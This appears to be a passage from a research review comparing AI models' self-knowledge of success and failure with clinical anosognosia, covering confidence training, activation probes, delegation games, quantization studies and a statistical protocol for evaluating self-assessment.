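Training models to state their confidence in single answers can have the same uneven effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The reward was z − (c − z)², where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

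They trace this to the confidence values the model uses before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, and it pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often that value appears. If a model outputs "20%" once in a thousand answers, training has almost no chance to reinforce that value, even where it would have been better. The model can lower its ECE by moving from one high value to another without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

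To fix this, they show the model examples of low confidence before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If a model solves a question 40% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so the targets still average 40%. They then balance the examples so that every target appears equally often, and they train the model's reasoning only on correct answers so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. This added step improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, with similar accuracy.

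This method contrasts right and wrong answers to the same question, which is close to what Hathidara thinks agents need. But a model judging a finished answer can examine its whole solution, whereas an agent three steps into a task may not have done anything yet that distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

Even with feedback, some mistakes may remain hard to catch. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence could be too high when a model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On medical questions about topics outside the training data, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with how consistently it answered, but at 0.81 with whether it was right. It gave high estimates to many questions it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training data, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.99. During training, models learned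 to track consistency first and accuracy later.

Two other papers change what the reward applies to. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) takes responses that are already good and gives extra weight to those whose quality the model judged accurately. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. The method trains this analysis separately from the answer, then trains the next agent in the chain to use the resulting confidence.

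The type of tool an agent uses probably affects how much overconfidence such training has to correct. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search makes agents more overconfident, while running code makes them less so. An agent gets direct feedback when its code fails, but a search can return plausible text even when the agent's approach is wrong.

### Both kinds of feedback in the same study

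The experiments so far are hard to compare because they use different models and tasks for each kind of feedback. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tried both kinds of feedback with models that answer questions about images. They asked each model how many of 100 questions it would get right on each of 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Without feedback, 26 open-weight models predicted on average that they would get 84% right, but they got 72%. When Kim and Moon compared pairs of tasks, the models' predictions identified the harder task only 52% of the time, while the average results of other models did so 94% of the time.

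To give feedback in the context, the researchers showed each model 2, 5 or 15 of its earlier answers to the same kind of question, marked right or wrong. The models mostly gave the share marked right as their predicted success rate. The same answers helped little without the marks, so the models were not working out their success rate by reviewing their answers. Repeating the observed share is reasonable but imprecise. With 15 answers and a true accuracy of 72%, it will typically be off by about 12 points.

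To give feedback through training, researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy on some kinds of task, then tested them on others. The trained models could predict their overall accuracy on the new kinds of task. These predictions drew on information about themselves, because a model trained on another model's results predicted that other model's accuracy instead. But when the trained models had to pick the harder of two new kinds of task, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time, and training on another model's results worked just as well.

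Both kinds of feedback therefore taught these models how good they were overall but little about their particular weaknesses. The training carried over to kinds of tasks that a model had no record of, which is an advantage over listing past results. Kim and Moon's models could have ranked tasks better by learning what is hard for models in general rather than what is hard for them in particular.

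The two kinds of feedback differ most when an agent's abilities change. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks during training and then gets better tools that raise its success rate to 60%. Its trained estimates may stay near 20% until it is trained again, while a record in the context would start to include the new successes. But the record starts empty in every session unless someone saves it, and Barkan and colleagues found that some models hardly change their estimates even with the record in context.

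## Signs of awareness that are not reported, in patients and in AI systems

Most of the measurements so far would miss anything a patient or an AI system registers but doesn't report. Researchers look in patients' movements for implicit awareness, which is behaviour that fits a deficit the patient denies. They also record brain signals that distinguish errors from correct responses. In AI systems, they can similarly study choices or read the numbers inside the network as it works.

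### Picking up a tray with one working arm

Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, tested twelve people with anosognosia for a paralysed arm. They showed each patient five objects, including a saucepan, an umbrella and a tray with six glasses on it, and asked how many hands the patient would use to lift the object and hold it level. All twelve patients said they could use both hands, and they then had to pick up the object.

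People who expect to lift an object with both hands grip it at one end, leaving the other end for the other hand, while people using one hand have to grip near the middle. The researchers recorded the position of the working hand, from 0% at the near end to 50% at the middle, and counted an average above 25% as implicit awareness. Five patients averaged above 25%, while two others gripped every object at the very end, as if they were about to use the paralysed hand too. Paralysed patients without anosognosia, even those with neglect, said they would use one hand and gripped near the middle.

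The evidence for implicit awareness is not strong. Four of the five patients averaged below 30%, and one of them only just passed, at 25.2%. Patients who have lifted things with one hand for months may have learned the right grip as a habit, without knowing anything about the other arm. The five who passed had their strokes 97 days earlier on average, versus 58 days for the other seven. One of the five, TD, had also acknowledged in an interview that his limbs were paralysed, but said he could still manage everyday activities. His grip may therefore reflect knowledge that he could report when asked a different question.

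Another patient, PS, appeared more or less aware of his paralysis depending on the question. In an interview about it, he scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 23, where higher scores mean less awareness. But he always said he would lift the objects with both hands, and he gripped most of them at one end. Moro and colleagues describe this as spoken awareness without implicit awareness. It looks more like good general knowledge of his paralysis with poor anticipatory awareness, because his prediction for each object was wrong and his grip matched the prediction.

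The same patients also tried five two-handed actions, such as clapping and dealing cards. They got 3 points for an action if they realised they couldn't do it before starting, 2 if they realised during the attempt, 1 if they realised only after failing, and 0 if they never did. Three patients counted as having emergent awareness, with totals of 8, 9 and 14 out of 15, but that number means little because the researchers set the cut-off at the top quarter of the twelve patients. All twelve recognised at least one failure. The scoring also gives the most points for realising before the attempt, which is closer to anticipatory than emergent awareness.

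None of these three was among the five with implicit awareness. Across all twelve, patients who gripped nearer the middle tended to score lower on the second task (a correlation of −0.68). This may be because someone who grips a tray in the middle lifts it successfully and sees no sign of a problem, while someone who grips it at the end sees it tip. Patients who lacked implicit awareness also tended to have damage in different brain areas from those who lacked emergent awareness, but Moro and colleagues warn that they had too few patients to be confident of this.

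### Reporting errors without the early brain signal

When people press the wrong button, scalp electrodes pick up a negative voltage within about a tenth of a second. Many researchers have wondered whether this signal makes people aware of the error. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, compared seven men with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring areas, near the front of the brain, with seven men whose damage was outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men.

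Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, while ignoring the arrows above and below it. After each of the 512 trials, they said "correct" or "wrong". Errors normally produce a much more negative voltage than correct responses. The difference was 9.6 microvolts in the healthy men and 10.6 in the men with damage elsewhere, but only 1.8 in the frontal patients.

The signal after errors was about normal in the frontal patients, but their correct responses also produced a negative voltage, so the signal barely distinguished errors from correct responses. Yet these patients reported their errors as well as the others did. On a score that accounts for both noticed errors and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, both patient groups averaged 97.7 and the healthy men averaged 99.0. A later brain signal, which other research links to conscious awareness of errors, was about the same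 in all three groups.

On the trial after an error, the error rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower for the men in the comparison groups but 1.8 points higher for the frontal patients. The standard error of the patients' figure was 2.7 points, so their true change could be zero. They slowed down after errors like everyone else. The frontal patients could say that they had made an error but didn't become more accurate, which is roughly the reverse of implicit awareness.

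Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. Scores this close to perfect could also hide a modest loss of awareness, and prompting people after every trial doesn't test whether they notice errors unprompted. Still, a researcher who saw only the early signal might have concluded that these men couldn't detect their errors. An internal signal that usually accompanies errors may not be the one people use to report them.

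### How a probe works

Researchers can look for similar signals in a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers can train a probe to predict success from these activations.

1. They give the model many tasks and record its activations at one layer and one token.
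2. They let the model do each task and label the activations 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. They fit the weights w and the constant b in p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations and σ turns any number into a probability. The model itself doesn't change.
4. They test the probe on new tasks.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, h₁ and h₂, and the fitted probe was σ(2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5). Activations of 1.2 and 0.4 give σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe predicts success. Activations of 0.3 and 0.9 give σ(−0.8) = 0.31, so it predicts failure.

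### Predicting success before the first word

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They compared the probes with two predictions based only on the question's text, one using which words it contained and the other using its length. The table shows some of their AUROC scores.

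| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
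| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

(Success means a correct single answer for the two Qwen mathematics rows, a correct majority vote of five for GPT-OSS, and at least one correct answer in five for programming.)

The probes usually beat the text features in mathematics, often by a wide margin. In programming the advantage was small, and for the DeepSeek model the words in the question did slightly better. A high AUROC from a probe therefore does not by itself show that the activations hold information beyond the topic of the question.

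The probe's predictions got worse when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. Part of this drop may be noise, because the mathematics scores are averages over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 28 of those at high reasoning, so a third of that score depends on two failures. But on nearly 3,000 other competition problems, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. The reason may be that success increasingly depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet when the probe makes its prediction.

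On the same competition problems, probes predicted how hard students had found a problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the predictions of the model's success were a better guide to its failures than how hard students had found the problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty.

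Their comparison shows only that it differs from human difficulty. In mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for probes on a model's own activations over probes on another model's. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, across different questions, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to question difficulty as a predictor of whether an answer was right. A probe could still use them to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

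An evaluator can use a probe's predictions even if the model can't. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the best model's 92% accuracy at about 30% of the cost.

### Low internal confidence, high stated confidence

Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't ask their models to estimate their own success, so their results can't show whether the models failed to report what the probes found. Other studies have compared models' stated confidence with their internal signals. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a small model identified objects in degraded images. Its stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in dim light, where it was right only 22% of the time. Its internal confidence detected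 errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, though from only about 100 images per condition. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes reach an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

These models resemble patients who deny a deficit that some other sign reveals. But a probe has an advantage because researchers train it on the model's actual successes and failures, while the model usually states its confidence without such training. Kale found that probes were better calibrated than stated confidence across facts, mathematics and logic, which is partly to be expected from training on outcomes. AUROC is a fairer comparison, although the probe's training can improve that too.

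Probes also miss some failures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe trained to predict correctness was worse at detecting failures caused by a lack of ability than at detecting near misses. Failures caused by a lack of ability are probably the worst ones to miss for an evaluator worried about overconfidence.

### Inferring confidence from choices

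Animals can't say how confident they are, so researchers let them skip difficult trials. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The aim is to maximise the team's score, and the model never has to state its confidence.

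Ackerman had asked each model the same questions beforehand, so he knew which ones it tended to get wrong. A model that can judge its own chances should pass those on. But a model could also pass on questions that merely look hard, so he controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. With these controls, the correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When he used the model's uncertainty over the answer options instead of its earlier results, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

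Surface cues often predicted the choices as well as these measures did, and sometimes they misled the models. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Some models hardly ever passed on a question even when the teammate had been right every time, so a low score can also mean that a model is reluctant to delegate.

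Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question it has answered before, without its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. To measure how often models change their answers without being told they were wrong, Ackerman also told them that their response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best only about half as often as they should have. The models that did well were not the same as in the Delegate Game, so judging one's chances of success and anticipating one's answer may be separate abilities.

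These games avoid the problem of unreliable reports, but they can't show implicit awareness in the clinical sense, because the models never denied anything. The models that declined contracts while stating high confidence are closer to the clinical case.

### Models stored at lower precision

Engineers often save memory by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which is called quantization. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) used quantization as an analogue of brain damage in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. They tested four models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

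Izawa and colleagues asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used. None of the models answered reliably. Some 4-bit versions answered more often that they were quantized, but the answers varied so much between quantization methods that the researchers attribute the change to general deterioration. Showing the models their own text didn't help, though video replays have restored awareness in some patients.

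Probes could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly from their activations. At the input layer, which the researchers had left unquantized, accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing. Immediately after the first quantized layer, it rose to nearly 100%. When the original model read text written by the three versions, a probe identified the source less than 40% of the time.

They then trained a small set of extra weights to report the precision. All three versions shared these weights and received the same prompts, so the right answer could be determined only from differences in their activations. After training, the models named their precision correctly every time, even when the researchers reworded the question.

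The ability didn't carry over to other quantization methods. With a method not used in training, the 8-bit models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also collapsed when the researchers kept the same method but changed how many weights it rounded together. Adding another method to the training didn't fix this. Training also made the undamaged 16-bit models more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized. The models had learned to label particular traces of rounding but not to recognise quantization in general.

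It is debatable whether the untrained models were missing anything that resembles awareness of a deficit. A doctor can see a stroke on a brain scan, but that doesn't show that the patient is implicitly aware of it. Changing a network's weights changes its activations, so a probe can detect the change whether or not the model represents it as damage. The 8-bit versions also produced text that was almost indistinguishable from the original's, so they may have had little deficit to detect. Information about how many bits its weights use wouldn't let a model predict which tasks it now fails. A closer parallel to anosognosia would be a 4-bit model that kept predicting the original's success rate for itself.

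### What "the information is there" shows

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested models that count objects in images by replacing activations with ones from a different image and checking whether the count changed. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations belonging to the objects, but replacing these had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer although probes could read little about the count from them, so a probe can also miss information that the model uses.

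The information may also be about something other than success, since a model can register an error and still recover from it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step calculations and, in some, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes distinguished altered from unaltered calculations with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which altered ones would end in a wrong answer. When asked for their confidence, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their error rates were about the same at both.

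Some apparently hidden information is available without a probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like knowledge the model couldn't express.

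But the model's own preference for YES over NO, calculated from its output probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose this preference is about 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. A model that answers YES whenever the preference is above 0 will always answer YES, although a threshold of 5 would separate the two. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output preference.

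The model's problem was therefore mostly a constant bias towards YES, which an outsider can correct using its output probabilities. On a task about following directions, neither the probe (0.58) nor the output preference (0.54) did much better than guessing when the route was long, probably because the model hadn't worked out the answer. A model that always gives the same answer may be biased, may have information that never reaches its output, or may have no information, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

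To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They averaged the model's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference couldn't simply reflect right and wrong answers. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions lowered its abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

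This is much better evidence that the model uses this information than a probe's accuracy is, but the researchers defined confidence as how strongly the model preferred its best answer to declining. The difference they added may therefore partly represent the tendency to decline, which would make its effect on how often the model declined less surprising. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the confidence models stated in a separate prompt helped predict which questions they declined, even after accounting for their output probabilities. Stated confidence is therefore sometimes related to what a model does.

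A model can use a signal of its own accuracy and still use it poorly. GPT-4o's output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. When it could decline, it turned down 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. Such an accurate signal should have allowed a much larger improvement. The instructions may have contributed to the shortfall, because they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o may often have declined based on whether a question seemed to have a correct answer, not on its own chance of getting it right.

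## How to design an evaluation that separates the measurements

None of the experiments described so far took all four measurements from the same AI system on the same tasks. An evaluation that did would also need a rule for deciding when two scores differ enough to suggest separate abilities. Neuropsychologists have worked on such rules for decades, because much of what they believe about how the mind is organised comes from patients who can do one thing but not another.

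### When two scores count as a dissociation

In a classical dissociation, a patient is impaired on one task and within the normal range on another. Noisy scores can produce this pattern by chance. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.65 both before and after a task, and an evaluator calls anything above 0.65 good and anything below it poor. If the measurement errors are independent, the evaluator will rate the model good at one and poor at the other in half of all evaluations.

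*Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) tested the classical rule on simulated patients and found that it very often identified a dissociation when the deficits on the two tasks were equal. Error rates became acceptable when the rule also required, as Crawford and Garthwaite had proposed, that the gap between the patient's two scores be unusual compared with the same gap in healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only this requirement is logically necessary, and that dropping the rest of the definition makes real dissociations easier to detect. The simpler rule suits AI systems because nobody has established a normal range for a model's AUROC.

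A gap of a given size between the two measures is more unusual when they are strongly correlated across models. Suppose 20 comparison models average 0.70 for predictions and 0.80 for post-task judgements, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each. The model under test scores 0.72 and 0.70. Despite these similar raw scores, it is 0.4 standard deviations above average at predicting and 2 below average at judging its work, a gap of 2.4. If the two scores are uncorrelated among the other models, such gaps have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so this one is only 1.7 standard deviations from the average. If the scores correlate at 0.6, the standard deviation is √(2 − 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.89 and the gap is 2.7 standard deviations from the average, which is rare.

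In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) tested how much the correlation between two measures affects which patients count as dissociated. They used two large groups of patients from a hospital in Rome and four pairs of measures, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Ignoring the correlation would have missed many patients with dissociations, especially when the measures were closely related. They also warn that unreliable tests correlate less with each other, which makes false dissociations more likely. An evaluator should therefore repeat each measurement and report how well the repeats agree.

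A double dissociation is stronger evidence, but it can be an illusion too. Bates and colleagues imagine two patients who differ only in how much they have lost of a single resource, such as attention. One task suffers in proportion to the loss. The other hardly suffers at first and then gets much worse. The scores might look like this:

| Attention left | Task that suffers steadily | Task that suffers late and steeply |
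| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75 | 98 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 |

Two patients can each be better at a different task even when both tasks depend only on attention, but the patient with more attention left will do better than the other on both. Patients should therefore be compared with each other on the same task, rather than comparing one patient's results across tasks. According to *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, if one measure rises while another falls between two conditions, they can't both be increasing functions of a single source of information. To show this for AI systems, one model has to predict its success better than another model does and also judge its finished work worse.

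The argument works only if a better ability always gives a better score, a condition that *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* also discusses. Expected calibration error doesn't meet this condition when the underlying trait is optimism. For example, suppose two models each solve half their tasks and differ only in optimism. The cautious model estimates 30% before each task and 60% afterwards, so its calibration errors are 0.2 and 0.1. The optimistic model's estimates are 20 points higher, so its errors are 0 and 0.3. It is therefore better calibrated before the task but worse calibrated afterwards. AUROC and signed overconfidence avoid this problem because adding 20 points to every estimate doesn't change AUROC and raises overconfidence by the same amount at both times.

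### The protocol

The steps below take all four measurements while keeping the answers apart.

1. Fix the model version, its settings, its tools and the tasks. Use the same probability scale throughout, and write down in advance which results would count as a dissociation.
2. Have the model attempt each task about ten times without asking it anything. The share of successes estimates its true chance on that task.
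3. For standing self-knowledge, open a fresh session with no task in it and ask what share of each kind of task the model can complete.
4. For anticipatory awareness, open a fresh session for each task and ask for the chance of success before any attempt. Do this several times and average the answers.
5. For emergent awareness, start new attempts and copy the session at set points. Ask the copy for the chance of success and whether anything has gone wrong, then discard it and let the original carry on. Record any errors that the original flags or undoes without a question.
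6. For post-task judgement, copy the finished session and ask the copy for the chance that the work is correct, before revealing the grade. Put the same question to a fresh session that has only the task and the finished work.
7. Tell the copy the grade and ask for its chance on another attempt at the same task. Then ask again in a fresh session.

Parts of this protocol have precedents. Suvarna and colleagues used 32 independent attempts per task. A single attempt can only give an estimated success rate of 0% or 100%. For a task that a model solves half the time, ten attempts give an estimate within about 31 percentage points of the true rate, and 32 attempts give one within about 17.

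In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, and did the tasks in runs separate from the forecasts. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but their median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. This suggests that the forecasts reflected the tasks rather than each model's own speed. An evaluation of success predictions can likewise check whether models' forecasts stay the same when their success rates differ.

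*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows the value of fixing the criteria beforehand. After each run, a separate call to the same model forecast the run's scores on the development cases, which the agent could see, and on the hidden test cases. Under the researchers' written plan, two findings together would mean that the agents couldn't tell whether their work would hold up: their forecasts were too high, and they expected less than half of the drop from development to hidden cases where that drop was largest. The forecasts were too high for every model. The agents expected 27% of the drop where the hidden cases differed by design, but 55% where the development cases came with answers, which narrowly missed the second criterion. Without the written plan, the researchers could easily have chosen a cut-off of 60% afterwards, and the 55% result would have met it.

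Evaluators can copy a session, which clinicians can't do with a patient. The copy has done the work, unlike Kaddour and colleagues' separate agents, and hasn't seen any earlier questions, unlike Barkan and colleagues' working agents. Comparing the copy with the fresh session in step 6 also shows whether remembering the work improves the judgement or only makes it more confident.

A model with no memory between sessions should give the same fresh answers in step 7 as in step 4, apart from random variation, so comparing them tests reliability rather than forgetting. Step 7 can test retention when the system keeps notes or has been trained on its results.

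### Counting false alarms

An agent that flags every step as doubtful will catch all its errors, so an evaluator scoring emergent awareness needs to know which steps were sound as well as which were wrong. The evaluator can either insert known errors in some of the runs or have people label the steps.

| | Errors flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
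| Anxious agent | 8 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 15% | 0.65 |
| Careful agent | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 75% | 0.79 |

The anxious agent would score best on a count of detected errors, as it would on the Dublin group's "hit" score. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is the average of the share of errors an agent flags and the share of sound steps it leaves unflagged. The careful agent's AUROC is (0.60 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.79. This puts error detection on the same scale as the other measurements, although reaching 0.79 may be much harder for one than for another. The comparison with other models' scores helps account for that difference in difficulty.

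An inserted error may be easier for a model to detect than one it would make itself, because the mistaken assumptions behind its own errors are still in place when it checks the work. It would be sensible to report natural and inserted errors separately.

### A predictor that knows only the task

A model that predicts its success before each task may get a high AUROC just by recognizing which tasks are hard. The simplest control is a separate predictor with no access to the model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes one for coding tasks that combines a general ability score for the agent with a difficulty estimate based on inputs such as the problem statement, the code and the test cases. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new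 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 0.786 from the problem statement alone. An agent whose own predictions score 0.75 on those tasks has not shown self-knowledge that predicts its success better than the problem statement does.

A second control measures the ceiling, which is the highest score a predictor could reach. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used each task's success rate in half of its recorded coding runs to predict the outcomes of the other half, with an AUROC of 0.97. Step 2 of the protocol provides all the data this control needs. A prediction score of 0.65 is poor if the ceiling is 0.97, but it might be the best possible score if the model has about a 50% chance of success on most tasks.

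An AUROC across tasks is suitable for testing predictions, but testing monitoring requires comparing attempts at the same task, as Hathidara does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the pairs in an ordinary AUROC compare runs from different tasks or models, so that score contains almost no information about how well an agent judges its current attempt.

The evaluator also has to stop the model from solving the task while predicting, for example by blocking edits and code execution, as Kaddour and colleagues did. For short tasks, the evaluator can collect predictions with hidden reasoning on and off and compare the AUROCs. If the AUROC is high only with reasoning on, the model may have solved the task before predicting, or it may need reasoning to assess a task at all. It helps to look for a complete solution in any reasoning the developer can see.

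### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The last control asks a different model to predict the same outcomes. It is tempting to conclude that a model knows itself if it beats the outsider, but it may just be a better forecaster. All four combinations are necessary to tell. Here is an invented example, with AUROC scores:

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
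| Model A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Model A is 0.05 better than Model B at predicting Model A's results, but it is also 0.05 better at predicting Model B's results, so its advantage is not specific to its own results. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar pattern with their probes on ordinary sets of questions. When a model's activations were the best predictor of its own success, they also predicted other models' success well.

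*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced a widely used version of the test, in which researchers train one model on a record of its own behaviour and another model on the same record. The models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than the other models did. Without training, most models' predictions matched their own behaviour no better than they matched another model's, and only GPT-4o did better than always predicting the most common answer, by a small margin.

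Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other's, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict their behaviour. The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, an outsider given the same histories, correlated at 0.28. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the advantage of models' explanations of their own answers held even against stronger models, and also held for the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to draw on.

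Some of the advantage may come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models' outputs better the more alike they were, and being the same model added no further benefit. A close relative, such as the previous version of the same model, is therefore a much stricter comparison than a model from another company.

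Most of the evidence is against models having a large advantage in predicting their own success. Xiao and colleagues found no advantage between Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' work, probably because it knew more of the right answers. A test with visible answers therefore mixes self-knowledge with knowledge of the subject. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on factual questions by testing on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained their probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on these disagreements could have learned to predict the other model's result and reverse it.

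Testing only on tasks where two models' results differ requires a large task set. If the models have the same result on 80% of tasks, a set of 100 leaves only 20 to compare. If a model predicts its own success no better than the outsider does, an evaluator can still use its estimates as long as they are accurate, but a cheaper model could have supplied them.

### How many tasks

Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks gave AUROC intervals that extended roughly 0.12 either side of the score. A standard formula shows where that figure comes from. With m successes and n failures, and estimates that rank them about as well as guessing, the standard error is

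√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)).

With 35 successes and 65 failures, the standard error is 0.061, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.12, in each direction.

| Tasks | Successes | Interval either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 35 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 140 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 560 | 0.03 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The mix of successes and failures also matters. A hundred tasks with ten successes provide less information than a hundred with 35, and so do a hundred with only ten failures. Evaluators should choose tasks that the model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, or replace the tasks as models improve.

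Comparing two measurements takes even more tasks. With 100 tasks, if the errors in the scores before and after the task are independent, the interval for the difference extends 0.17 on either side. The largest difference between prediction and ordinary review in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment was 0.09. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,150 tasks. Using the same tasks for both measurements helps, because an unusual mix of tasks then affects both scores. If the errors correlate at 0.5, about 580 tasks would be enough.

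Adding 900 new tasks improves precision much more than running the same 100 tasks ten times, though repeating tasks is cheaper. Srinivasan and colleagues examined 147,002 coding runs and found that attempts at the same task mostly end the same way, with a correlation between 0.71 and 0.82. At a correlation of 0.8, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 122 attempts at different tasks (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 122). For the same reason, the evaluator should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, not individual runs.

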